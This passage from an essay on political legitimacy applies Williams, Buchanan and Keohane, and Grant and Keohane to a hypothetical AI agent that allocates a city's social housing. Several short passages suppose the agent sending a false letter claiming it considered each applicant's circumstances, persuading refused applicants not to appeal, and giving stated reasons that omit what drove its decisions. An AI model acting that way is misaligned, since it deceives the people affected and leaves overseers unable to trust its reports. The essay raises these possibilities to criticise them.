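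The students found a process fairer when they could speak after the decision, even though they knew it was final. Lind and colleagues warned that people are even more likely to respond this way when a decision-maker hides from them that speaking cannot change the decision.

### Williams's critical theory principle

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) proposes a "critical theory principle", under which people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. Williams starts from the idea that power can't justify itself, so a state that tells people they would be wrong to resist it owes each of them a justification. Their acceptance of that justification isn't always enough, because rulers can drill people into accepting their rule.

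Williams was writing about states, but a city has a similar power over people who have nowhere else to live. Suppose 600 of the 900 refused applicants tell a survey that they accept the decision, and interviewers then find out why:

- 200 read the published rules and checked the facts on their own file.
- 150 believed a letter telling them that an official had reviewed their case, although no official had.
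- 150 are afraid that complaining would harm their application next year.
- 100 have had the same letter for years and no longer think about it.

The frightened applicants are the clearest case for Williams's principle, because they accept the city's power only out of fear of how the city might use it. The 150 who believed the letter aren't afraid, but their acceptance is no better as evidence, because the city obtained it with a false statement.

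Williams admits that it's hard to say when power has "produced" acceptance. The city also caused the first 200 people to accept the decision, by publishing its rules. If that disqualified their acceptance, no decision-maker could earn acceptance that counts. Aytac (*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, 2021) interprets the principle as a test of whether people could accept the justification on reflection. On this reading, the city should ask whether applicants would still accept the decision if they understood how they had come to accept it. The 200 probably would, because the rules and the facts on their files are still correct. Many of the 150 who believed the letter would not. Aytac argues that this test conflicts with Williams's aim of deriving political standards from politics itself, but a city can use the test without sharing that aim.

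Finding out whether applicants are keeping quiet out of fear requires a different test. Telling them more about the process would change nothing, because frightened applicants already know why they are keeping quiet. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the housing office might change what they say.

The principle rules out bad evidence of legitimacy, but that doesn't prove a decision illegitimate. A council with every right to allocate the flats could still send a misleading letter. *Critical Responsiveness*, an essay on political realism, goes further, arguing that social scientists can evaluate whether power is legitimate by studying how people come to believe that it is, without relying on moral commitments. Such a study could show that only 200 of the 600 who accepted the decision did so for good reasons. It is harder to see how it could show whether 200 out of 900 is enough, or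 what the city owes the other 700.

### When the agent defends its own decision

An official who turns down hundreds of people has little time to argue with each of them, but an AI agent can discuss the decision with all of them at once. A manager who wants fewer appeals can tell the agent to be convincing.

AI systems are already better at persuading people than skilled humans are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to charity, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and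 talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people felt lied to was also nearly unrelated to the share of false claims they heard from the AI or their human partner (a correlation of 0.05). An applicant who received 37 claims about the waiting list would probably be no better at telling when they were being misled.

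Most of the effect fades. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But if applicants have a month to appeal, the effect only has to last that long to keep some of them from appealing.

Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them. This changed their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which changed attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier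 experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that AI's success in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world.

A housing office can force people into that conversation by making the agent the only way to get reasons or lodge an appeal. Ruth would then have to listen to the agent's case first, so her situation would be closer to the 21-point conversation than to the eight weeks of hints. But she may be harder to persuade, because she knows her own circumstances and has far more at stake than someone discussing economic policy. None of these experiments tested whether an AI can talk people out of challenging a decision about their own home.

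Persuasion can be fair. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If the agent convinces Ruth that Leila applied a week earlier by showing her the dates, it has treated Ruth fairly. The distinction is harder to apply when the agent gives Ruth dozens of reasons that she could inspect in principle but can't check in practice.

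### Explanations that reassure without informing

Some explanations satisfy people while telling them very little. MacCoun cites research in which members of disadvantaged groups readily accepted "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but little content. For example, "Your application received lower priority under our allocation framework" might satisfy a refused applicant who would have questioned a letter with no explanation.

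People can find false explanations more satisfying than true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. The people it argued into the theory rated it as more informative, and afterwards trusted AI more, than the people it argued out of the theory. Later corrections undid the change in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

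A city could mislead people this way without anyone intending to. Suppose it tries two letters on 450 refused applicants each. The first accurately says that the agent gave no weight to anything outside the criteria, and 90 people appeal. The second says that the agent "carefully considered your individual circumstances", and 30 appeal. A manager who keeps whichever letter brings fewer appeals will choose the second. An agent instructed to reduce appeals could make the same choice without a manager. And since a model's stated reasons can leave out what drove its decision, the city's staff might not notice that the letter is false.

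### Getting used to it

The 100 applicants who no longer think about the decision are harder to classify, because nobody has deceived or threatened them. Stone and Mittelstadt call the cause "embeddedness". The more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to re-examine its legitimacy, and the more likely they are to overlook unethical behaviour. This applies to automated systems because they help deliver many services that people depend on, and it applies more strongly when the system is part of a digital platform that people also depend on. Automated systems also seem more acceptable because they appear objective, and the secrecy of many commercial systems makes it difficult to check whether they are.

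Accepting something out of habit can be reasonable. People who have had clean water for 20 years don't need to check it every morning, as long as someone would notice if it became dirty. But if the housing agent started to make twice as many mistakes, most applicants wouldn't notice, because they would get the same letter. Twenty years without complaints would therefore be little evidence that the agent was making few mistakes.

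People who depend on a decision-maker have a motive, besides habit, to see its decisions as legitimate. It's unpleasant, for example, to believe that the only landlord you can afford cheats its applicants. MacCoun describes research on "system justification", in which people come to see existing arrangements as legitimate even when those arrangements harm them. But MacCoun thinks it's unclear how far this explains people's reactions to procedures, because many of the strongest findings about those reactions come from disputes between two private citizens, which aren't about the wider system.

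### Why ask people at all?

Surveys are still useful because perceived legitimacy affects how people behave. Applicants who consider the process a sham may stop sending in documents or start exaggerating on their forms, and the agent would then make more mistakes. Disapproval can also help people who want change, as in Stone and Mittelstadt's example of campaigns against Nike's and Apple's use of sweatshop labour.

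Objections are also more useful than acceptance, because they usually contain claims that someone can check. If 40 refused applicants complain and 25 of them report that the agent recorded the wrong number of rooms, the city can check the forms. The 600 who accepted the decision give it nothing to check. Williams notes that a complaint doesn't prove that someone is owed a justification, since anyone with a grievance can complain, and that silence doesn't prove that no justification is owed. The city should therefore investigate complaints without assuming they are right, and shouldn't treat a drop in complaints as good news until it knows the cause.

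### Telling earned acceptance from induced acceptance

One check is whether people still accept a decision once they know how it was made. An auditor could tell a sample of refused applicants how the agent reached its decision, whether any official read their file, and what instructions the agent had for talking to them, then ask again whether they accept the result.

Similar disclosures have reduced political persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people beforehand that a chatbot would try to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues studied. A simple label made little difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a brief general warning reduced persuasion. But acceptance based on evidence can persist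 despite disclosure. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Telling them that it would try to persuade them didn't clearly weaken the effect, but forbidding the AI to use evidence did.

Warnings can also lead people to doubt decisions they were right to accept. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party made its corrections 28 per cent less persuasive. The auditor should therefore give applicants specific facts, such as "no official read your file", and avoid general warnings about AI. If acceptance falls after a general warning, the city can't tell whether people have recognised a bad process or become suspicious of a good one.

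Another check is to secretly make the process worse and see whether acceptance falls. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI advice on reasoning questions. Some people had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each question, they trusted the good assistant 67 per cent of the time and the bad one 21 per cent. When they got no feedback, the bad assistant still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the good one. Refused applicants are like the people who got no feedback, because nobody tells them whether the agent was right. Similarly, in the experiments with judges, giving a judge the final say made an algorithm seem fairer even when the judge barely looked at its recommendation.

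The city shouldn't try this on real applicants, who would lose homes because of it. It could instead give 400 volunteers made-up cases and interview all of them, but let the interview affect the ranking for only half. If 60 per cent of each half accepted a refusal, the city couldn't cite acceptance as evidence that the real interviews are good, though the result wouldn't show that they are bad. The auditor could then tell the volunteers which kind of interview they had and ask again. If acceptance stayed near 60 per cent among those whose interview counted and fell to 20 per cent among the rest, informed acceptance would be worth measuring.

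Acceptance could pass both checks without giving anyone the right to decide. The hacker who allocates every flat correctly could publish each step and win the applicants' informed approval, but would still have no right to allocate the flats.

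## What can be learned from the legitimacy of global institutions?

Global institutions face a similar objection to the hacker, because many of the people they affect never gave them the job. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for trade between countries, has patent policies that affect who can get essential medicines, but the patients never voted for it. The United Nations Security Council can put people on a sanctions blacklist. Countries can't easily leave these institutions, either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a country has to belong to the WTO to participate effectively in the world economy, and must accept many intrusive rules in return. Someone who can't afford private rent is in a similar position with a city's housing agent.

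Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for deciding when a global institution has the right to rule. They wrote it for institutions that are new and still changing, and whose proper goals people disagree about, which is also true of AI agents. They present the standard as provisional.

People rarely argue about the legitimacy of driving on the left, because once the rule exists it suits almost everyone to follow it. With trade rules, every country might prefer any of several possible organisations to having none, but still disagree with the others about which is best. A shared standard of legitimacy is meant to help countries support the same organisation despite this disagreement, which is one reason it asks for less than full justice.

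### Why consent and voting fall short

On the traditional view, a global institution is legitimate if states created it through the recognised procedures of international law. Buchanan and Keohane object that many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' human rights. A dictator who has no right to rule can't pass that right on to an institution. Similarly, a city that has no authority over the flats can't gain it by installing an agent.

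Defenders of state consent can reply that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that requiring it would also give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. Karlsson Schaffer (2010) objects in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* that some institutions don't represent weak states on equal terms, and that the UN could not exist without its commitment to state consent. These are good reasons to keep consent as a safeguard, but they don't show that a dictator's consent gives an institution any claim on the people the dictator rules.

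The consent of democratic states is a more promising basis for legitimacy, but staying out of the WTO would hurt a small democracy so much that its consent is barely voluntary. Even within one country, officials make many decisions that voters never consider. A global institution adds more links between voters and decisions, leaving voters with only nominal influence. A democratic government also answers to its own citizens, although its choices may hurt foreigners more. Since democracies tend to be richer, an institution that needed only their consent might serve the world's poorest people worse.

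Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. They give no single democracy a veto, since a body set up to restrain unjust wars doesn't lose its legitimacy when a democracy waging one objects. Karlsson Schaffer asks why they keep a condition they have shown to be so weak, and whether Iceland's consent should count as much as India's, but they don't say. The condition makes more sense as a check on the institution than as a source of its authority, because even a reluctant member can threaten to leave.

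Global democracy would give everyone an equal say, but it needs a worldwide political structure and a public used to discussing common problems, and neither exists. A federation of today's states would include many undemocratic ones. Lefkowitz adds that people have a duty to accept common rules only when they can't treat one another justly without them. Two countries that can avoid harming each other by limiting their dealings may choose whether to share rules. The housing applicants have no such choice, because any way of dividing 100 flats among 1,000 people affects them all. So this argument against a world parliament doesn't apply to a local vote.

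AI developers face the same difficulties. A developer can say that its customers chose its model, but their consent counts only as far as they have the right to decide. An elected council has a stronger right than most customers. But its choice may be barely voluntary if every supplier uses the same model, and many steps separate a resident's vote from how the model reads a doctor's letter.

### What an institution has to do

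Buchanan and Keohane add three criteria for an institution's conduct. One is minimal moral acceptability, which means the institution must not persist in serious injustices, chiefly violations of human rights. Because people disagree about the full list of rights, the criterion covers only the least controversial ones, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence. Suppose the housing agent posts letters to the last address on file, and for a few applicants this is the home of a violent partner they have fled. The first such letter might be a terrible accident. But if the city learns of the problem and does nothing, it can't make up for that by halving the number of misallocated flats.

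The protections people need can change as institutions create new dangers. People have always had an interest in physical security, but they needed a right to due process only once there were police and courts that could wrongly lock them up. An agent that can search 1,000 families' medical letters in minutes may create a need for protections that were unnecessary when the letters were kept in a filing cabinet.

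Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The agent might notice from the letters that 40 families can't afford food. Someone should probably help them, but the developer doesn't have a duty to feed them just because it can find them, and the allocation of flats isn't illegitimate just because the developer doesn't feed them.

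Under the second criterion, comparative benefit, an institution must provide benefits that people couldn't get without it. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without committing serious injustices, and switching to it wouldn't be too disruptive. This is less strict than Arneson's view, because an institution may fall somewhat short of the best feasible alternative. But if it keeps turning down improvements it could make, people can infer that its leaders are incompetent or don't care about its purpose. One example is the UN's Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003 and whose members included notorious human rights abusers.

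Institutional integrity, the third criterion, means that an institution's conduct must roughly match its own procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which in the 1990s let Iraq sell oil under strict controls to pay for food imports while sanctions continued, failed this test badly. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. For Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge is that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own procedures for accountability. They also cite political scientist Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, was more lenient in the 1990s towards countries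 with rich and powerful patrons.

A city would fail the integrity test if it promised that an official reviewed every refusal, but its records showed one official approving 900 refusals at four seconds each. This failure would matter even if nearly all the refusals were correct. Comparative benefit measures only what an institution delivers now, whereas integrity gives people some reason to expect it to keep delivering when its circumstances or goals change.

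None of the criteria is strictly necessary. Buchanan and Keohane call them "counting principles", a term from John Rawls, meaning that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. An institution without integrity might still be legitimate if it protected basic human rights and the alternatives were worse. But doing well on one criterion doesn't always make up for doing badly on another. A trade body that abused human rights couldn't excuse itself by pointing to gradual progress on tariffs.

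### What outsiders need to know

People outside an institution often can't tell whether it meets these criteria, and they disagree about whether it should meet higher ones. Buchanan and Keohane respond to both problems by requiring what they call epistemic virtues, which concern the information an institution produces and who can use it.

Buchanan and Keohane think it is misleading to say, as critics often do, that global institutions lack accountability, because an institution can be accountable without answering to the people it affects. Accountability requires standards, information about whether an institution meets them, and someone able to penalize it if it doesn't. The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, has traditionally had all of these, but it has been accountable to its biggest donors. This gives the people affected by its loans no meaningful say, and may even entrench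 the bank's faults. A city could make the same mistake with its AI housing agent. If the finance department can cancel the supplier's contract when hotel bills rise, but applicants can do nothing when the agent misreads their letters, the supplier is accountable only to the department and has a strong reason to put keeping hotel bills down ahead of reading letters correctly.

An institution must therefore let people contest the terms of accountability, including the standards it has to meet, who judges it and whose interests the judges represent. This is why Buchanan and Keohane distinguish narrow from broad transparency.

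Narrow transparency gives the current judges the information they need to apply the current standards. Broad transparency also gives outsiders the information they need to challenge those standards. Even narrow transparency takes more than releasing data. The judges must be able to get the information without unreasonable effort or expense, someone has to put it together and interpret it, it has to reach the judges, and they must want to use it. Councillors who receive 1,000 unsorted log files the night before a vote can't use the information in them.

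Suppose the city reports that the officials gave 20 flats to the wrong applicants and the agent only 10. These figures are correct by the council's criteria, so they may be enough for narrow transparency. But by the standard of residents who put waiting time before need, the agent did slightly worse than the officials. To discover this, those residents would need anonymised records of how long successful and unsuccessful applicants had waited. Without those records, they could still say the council was measuring the wrong thing, but they couldn't show how much difference it made.

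Institutions must also justify their most controversial policies in public, early enough for critics to respond. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedure of administrative law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it. The city could publish the agent's draft instructions a month before the allocation. A tenants' group might then notice that the instructions don't cover a family sleeping on a relative's floor, and the council could decide how to treat such families before the agent had to.

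Charities, journalists and academics do much of the checking, but each knows only part of what an institution is doing. Its staff can't tell how much these outsiders know between them or when someone will combine it. Buchanan and Keohane call this "productive uncertainty", because it gives staff a reason to behave well. A housing charity might have 60 refusal letters, a newspaper a leaked contract and a university team its own tests of the model. A manager tempted to move the hotel families up the list couldn't be sure that nobody would compare this evidence. On this view, legitimacy depends partly on an institution's surroundings. A town with no newspaper or housing charity may have a weaker claim to use an agent than a large city using the same one.

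Openness can also do harm. Negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which makes the talks more likely to break down. Buchanan and Keohane still want a strong presumption of openness, because public debate can correct the harm done by too much transparency, but people can't respond to a decision they don't know about.

### When an institution refuses to answer

It can be very hard to measure how well a global institution solves the problems it exists to solve, but it's much easier to see whether it answers reasonable questions. Buchanan and Keohane therefore use openness as a proxy for the three criteria. If an institution persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, people should presume that it is illegitimate, even if they can't measure its performance. They compare such an institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic examine it, which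 gives the buyer good reason to suspect a fault without having found one.

A city's refusal to allow an audit is a reason to distrust its agent only if cities with bad agents refuse more often than cities with good ones. Suppose 100 cities use housing agents, of which 80 work well and 20 work badly, and an independent auditor asks to examine them all. If 10 per cent of the cities with good agents refuse and 70 per cent of those with bad agents do, there are eight refusals over good agents and 14 over bad ones. An agent whose city refuses then has a 64 per cent chance of being bad (14 out of 22), up from 20 per cent before the request. But if half of each group refuses because the suppliers' contracts forbid audits, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

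Commercial secrecy could therefore make the proxy useless by giving good and bad deployers the same reason to refuse disclosure. Buchanan and Keohane have a partial answer. If outsiders generally treat secrecy as a sign of illegitimacy, institutions with good records have a strong reason to disclose more, and those that still refuse are more likely to have something to hide. A city can also decline to sign a contract that forbids audits, and if it signs one when it could have declined, it can't use the contract as an excuse for refusing an audit.

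Openness is weaker evidence of legitimacy than secrecy is of illegitimacy, because people who can judge an open institution may find that it is terrible. Buchanan and Keohane also require institutions to generate the necessary information, as well as release it. A city that had never rechecked any of its refusals would therefore fail their standard, even if it withheld nothing.

### What the critics say

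Buchanan and Keohane's full proposal, the Complex Standard, combines the continuing consent of democratic states with the three criteria and the demands for information. Christiano objects that people have reason to go along with decisions they disagree with only if they had a democratic say or reached a free and fair agreement, and the standard guarantees neither. Buchanan and Keohane had already argued in 2006 that meeting their standard would serve democratic values such as public deliberation and equal concern for everyone's interests, but they accept that it doesn't require everyone affected to take part in judging an institution's goals. Much of Christiano's objection therefore still holds, because someone who can criticise a decision still has less power over it than someone who can vote on it.

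Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’*, make a similar argument about AI. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and they think the people affected should be able to take part in that decision as equals. They compare the EU's ideal of "trustworthy AI" with Microsoft's similar-sounding "responsible AI". A chain of elections and delegation connects the EU's rules to its citizens, but no such chain exists for Microsoft's. They accept in principle that public administrations can use AI to decide welfare applications under existing law, but they object to letting an AI set a community's goals. On this view, the housing agent could be legitimate as long as the council decides what the flats are for.

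Lefkowitz defends the Complex Standard by giving it a more modest role. On this instrumental view, meeting the standard is evidence that people treat others more justly by following an institution's rules than by trusting their own judgement. An institution that persistently violated human rights, or enforced its rules selectively, couldn't plausibly be making an honest effort to learn what justice requires. The bar may be quite low for international law, because even a flawed institution may be less biased than national politicians, who usually know little about people in other countries and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens.

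An attractive implication of this version is that people are unlikely to be at fault for ignoring a secretive institution if they have no reason to believe it judges better than they do, even if it does. An applicant who rejected an accurate list from a city that explained nothing would be making an understandable mistake. The low bar is less attractive, because the old housing officials, like the agent, would probably clear it.

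Karlsson Schaffer mainly objects that Buchanan and Keohane treat political conflict as a lack of knowledge. An institution set up to prevent irregular migration might benefit governments in both rich and poor countries while harming the migrants. More information wouldn't settle whether that counts as a comparative benefit, because people disagree about whose benefit matters. Nor would it settle residents' disagreement about need and waiting time. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge moral disagreement and respond by letting outsiders contest an institution's goals, but someone eventually has to decide. The criticism is more damaging for the WTO than for the city, where residents can at least elect a council to make that decision.

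In *Just International Normative Structure*, Choe (2012) argues that the standard is hard to apply because its criteria are matters of degree, so nothing marks the point at which an institution becomes legitimate, and some criteria seem to describe good management more than the right to rule. Choe also finds that the standard doesn't require impartial review and has no means of enforcement. An American bank that lends to a poor customer must obey laws against predatory lending and discrimination, but the World Bank faces no comparable laws when it attaches conditions to a loan to a poor country.

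The lack of a clear line is tolerable, since few people would expect a slight difference between two institutions to make one wholly legitimate and the other not at all. The lack of impartial review is more serious. A charity could embarrass the city with the published figures, but Ruth would still need someone independent who could review her file and change the decision. Abiri's principles for legitimate AI include this under contestation and remedy, which covers accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress.

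### Does the public care more about procedure or performance?

Buchanan and Keohane's standard is about having the right to rule, but they note that global institutions also need the public to believe they have it. In late 2016, researchers ran a survey experiment on what affects confidence in international organisations, with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some people read a sentence praising an organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, or that the IMF responds on time to financial crises, while others read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each kind of praise raised the average rating.

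| | Democratic quality | Technocratic quality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 0.425 (open decisions) | 0.460 (efficient decisions) | 0.256 (an equal say) |
| Performance | 0.528 (promoting democracy within countries) | 0.368 (solving problems) | 0.383 (sharing benefits equally) |

The average is 0.38 for procedure and 0.43 for performance, so the two mattered about equally. Five of the six kinds of sentence raised confidence in the IMF, but only the two about democracy clearly did so for the UN's work on security, and none did for its work on climate change. This may be because people expect more of institutions with more power, and the IMF has a great deal. If so, they will probably expect more of an agent that allocates homes than of one that recommends films. But people also know less about the IMF, so a single sentence may have changed their view of it more. Every sentence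 was also favourable, so some of the effect may come from hearing anything good about an organisation.

Researchers also ran survey experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom about international cooperation on cross-border air pollution. Again, both the process and the results affected public support. The prospect of better results hardly changed how people judged the process, but people tolerated poor results less when the process was also poor. If the same is true of housing, a good procedure will help the city most in a year when its agent does badly.

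Procedure matters much more in these surveys than in the Swedish experiments, where getting the decision they wanted affected people's acceptance far more than procedure did. Performance in the surveys means how well an institution does its job, not whether it gave the respondent what they wanted, and no respondent had just lost a vote or a flat. The surveys are therefore a better guide to what residents in general will think of the agent than to how the 900 will react to their letters. *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026) reviews surveys about AI from several countries and finds that people's views similarly depend on how transparent, fair and accountable the process seems, as well as on how it performs and who benefits.

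### Where the comparison breaks down

States created the WTO and can renegotiate its rules, but no state created the companies that build most of the leading AI models. The democratic part of the Complex Standard therefore barely applies to these companies, unless a public body has given one of them a task. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents", which are authorised to decide on other people's behalf, from "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as transparency and accountability. A developer that published its test results and welcomed auditors might become an agent of democracy, but this wouldn't authorise it to make decisions for other people.

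A high rating on the remaining criteria should therefore not make up for a developer's missing authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that if we discuss how fairly someone uses power before asking whether they should have it, we tacitly endorse their having it. A company that writes its own promises can also pass the integrity test more easily, by promising very little.

Some private bodies make rules that many people accept, such as the schemes that certify sustainable timber, fish and coffee. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, notes that these schemes, despite their limited scope, face much stricter demands for democracy and deliberation than intergovernmental bodies do. This describes what people demand rather than what they ought to demand, but it suggests that AI companies shouldn't expect the public to hold them to a lower standard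 than the UN just because they are private.

Agents also decide individual cases, whereas global institutions mostly make rules for countries. Buchanan and Keohane judge institutions by patterns, such as persistent injustice or an egregious gap between promises and conduct. Ten wrongful refusals out of 900 might not be a pattern, and a good overall rating doesn't help those 10 people. Their main reason for following rules one dislikes is also weaker here. They argue that institutions can reliably provide their benefits only if people coordinate, which requires treating the rules as binding. That explains why a family should keep to its slot for the lift, but a refused applicant has nothing to coordinate, so the argument gives them at most a reason not to interfere. The Security Council's blacklists are a closer parallel because they name individuals, and a person listed by mistake needs a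 review of their own case as much as Ruth does.

The third difference is speed. Global institutions take years to build and are costly to replace, so Buchanan and Keohane value stability and would rather reform a flawed but legitimate institution than reject it. A city might be able to replace the model behind its agent in an afternoon. Comparative benefit is therefore a more demanding test for the agent, because a better model may appear every few months and the city can't argue that switching would be too expensive.

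But quick replacement also makes an agent's record outdated. Suppose an auditor spends three months finding that the agent misplaces 10 flats, and the developer replaces the model in the fourth month. The finding then describes a system that no longer makes decisions. Someone who has studied the WTO for years can still use most of what they know after its leadership changes, but a charity may learn little about the new model's mistakes from its 60 refusal letters.

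The city could deal with this by running each new version on the same test files and publishing the results before the version handles real applications. It could also require the supplier to give notice of every change and keep the old version available until all appeals are over. The council's criteria, the test files, the appeals process and the officials responsible would then stay in place whenever the model changed. It makes more sense to apply the Complex Standard to this whole arrangement than to whichever model the city is using.

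## Who may authorise an AI agent, and who can hold it to account?

The city can keep its criteria, test files and appeals process when it changes the model, but somebody needs the right to set these up, and in a democracy that right is supposed to come from voters. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes the strict version of this rule in German constitutional law. If the state interferes with someone's freedom or property, a statute passed by the elected legislature must allow it, and the official who acts must owe the job to a government that parliament put in office. Germany sometimes lets private bodies use public powers, for example because of their expertise, but each exception needs a justification.

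### Where the chain breaks

Voters elect the council, which sets the criteria for the flats. The housing department buys an agent from a supplier, which builds it on a developer's model. Each passes on a task and leaves some choices open.

Suppose the council gives priority to "urgent medical need" without defining it. The supplier's engineer has to define it, and decides that a need is urgent if a doctor asks for a move within three months. Forty applicants have letters that describe severe depression but give no deadline, so none of them gets priority. The model also has tendencies from its training, such as how readily it accepts a claim without supporting documents. The council didn't vote for the engineer's definition or the model's tendencies, and probably doesn't know about either.

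These habits differ between models. Engel and colleagues gave four language models three moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In the best-known one, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley, all four intervened more often than people did. In the other two, which involved pushing someone off a bridge and letting a patient die to save five others, Claude was very reluctant to intervene, while the other three did so readily. Answers to trolley problems don't show how a model would rank housing applicants, but they suggest that a city could change the moral assumptions behind its decisions by switching supplier, without holding a vote or noticing the change.

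Officials fill gaps in the rules too, but they hold public jobs, and if one reads "urgent" too narrowly, a councillor can ask for an explanation and overrule the reading. Democracies also delegate power to unelected bodies such as central banks. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, this works because those who delegate can monitor the body, assess its performance and take the power back. A council can't monitor, assess or withdraw a rule it has never seen.

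The city could tell the agent to set aside any file that the criteria don't settle, so that the council can decide what "urgent" means before anyone loses a flat. This would catch only the gaps the agent recognises. The city would have to test the agent on invented files to find habits it picked up in training.

### Answering to the boss or to the people affected

People who want more accountability may still disagree about which institutions are already accountable. The World Bank answers to governments but not to the poor people its loans affect, so its officials consider it accountable and charities don't. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, trace the disagreement to two models of accountability. In the delegation model, decision-makers answer to those who gave them their power, while in the participation model they answer to the people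 their decisions affect.

In national elections, voters both delegate the power and live with the results, so the difference between the two roles is hard to see. It's easier to see in the housing case, where the department answers to a council elected by the whole city, but the 1,000 applicants are a small part of the electorate and some of them can't vote.

Grant and Keohane also distinguish two kinds of delegation. An employee is supposed to do what the employer wants, so any departure from that is a failure. A trustee has discretion and must use it to carry out the duties of an office. Judges are trustees, and one of their duties is to refuse unlawful requests from the people who appointed them.

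An agent that obeys every instruction is like an employee, and that is dangerous if a manager tells it to favour the families whose hotel bills the city pays. An agent that could refuse would be more like a trustee, but it would need discretion that nobody has voted to give it. It seems better to give the trustee's duties to the officials, who should not be able to change the agent's instructions without leaving a record that councillors can read.

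Accountability, in Grant and Keohane's sense, always comes after someone has acted. A president's veto is a check on power because it stops a law from taking effect, whereas impeachment holds someone to account for what they have already done. Similarly, requiring an official to approve the list before the letters go out is a check, and an appeal is a form of accountability.

Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding powerful bodies to account in world politics. Each has an equivalent for the housing agent, but a refused applicant can start very few of them.

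| Mechanism | Equivalent for the housing agent | Can a refused applicant start it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The head of housing disciplines the manager who wrote the instructions | No |
| Supervisory | The council questions the department and changes its orders | Only by persuading a councillor |
| Fiscal | The finance department withholds money | No |
| Legal | A court or tribunal reviews the refusal | Yes, with enough time and help |
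| Market | Other cities stop buying the agent | No |
| Peer | Other housing bodies criticise the city | No |
| Public reputation | A newspaper reports the mistakes | Yes, if a newspaper is interested |

Grant and Keohane count the market as a form of participation because customers and investors can take their money elsewhere. But the customers for an AI housing agent are cities, and applicants who can't afford private rent can't take their money elsewhere.

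Companies don't fit the delegation model because nobody delegated their power to them. If accountability required delegation, an AI developer would not be accountable to the applicants. Grant and Keohane answer that people can hold a company to public standards even if it has broken no law, as activists did with Nike in the 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories. This gives the public some influence over developers, but only over those that care about their reputation.

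### Should everyone affected have a say?

The participation model rests partly on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) notes that many supporters of this principle apply it to companies as well as governments. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political theorist Robert Goodin says that sharing votes only with neighbours made sense when people mostly affected those who lived nearby, which is much less true now. For example, an AI developer on another continent can affect who gets a flat.

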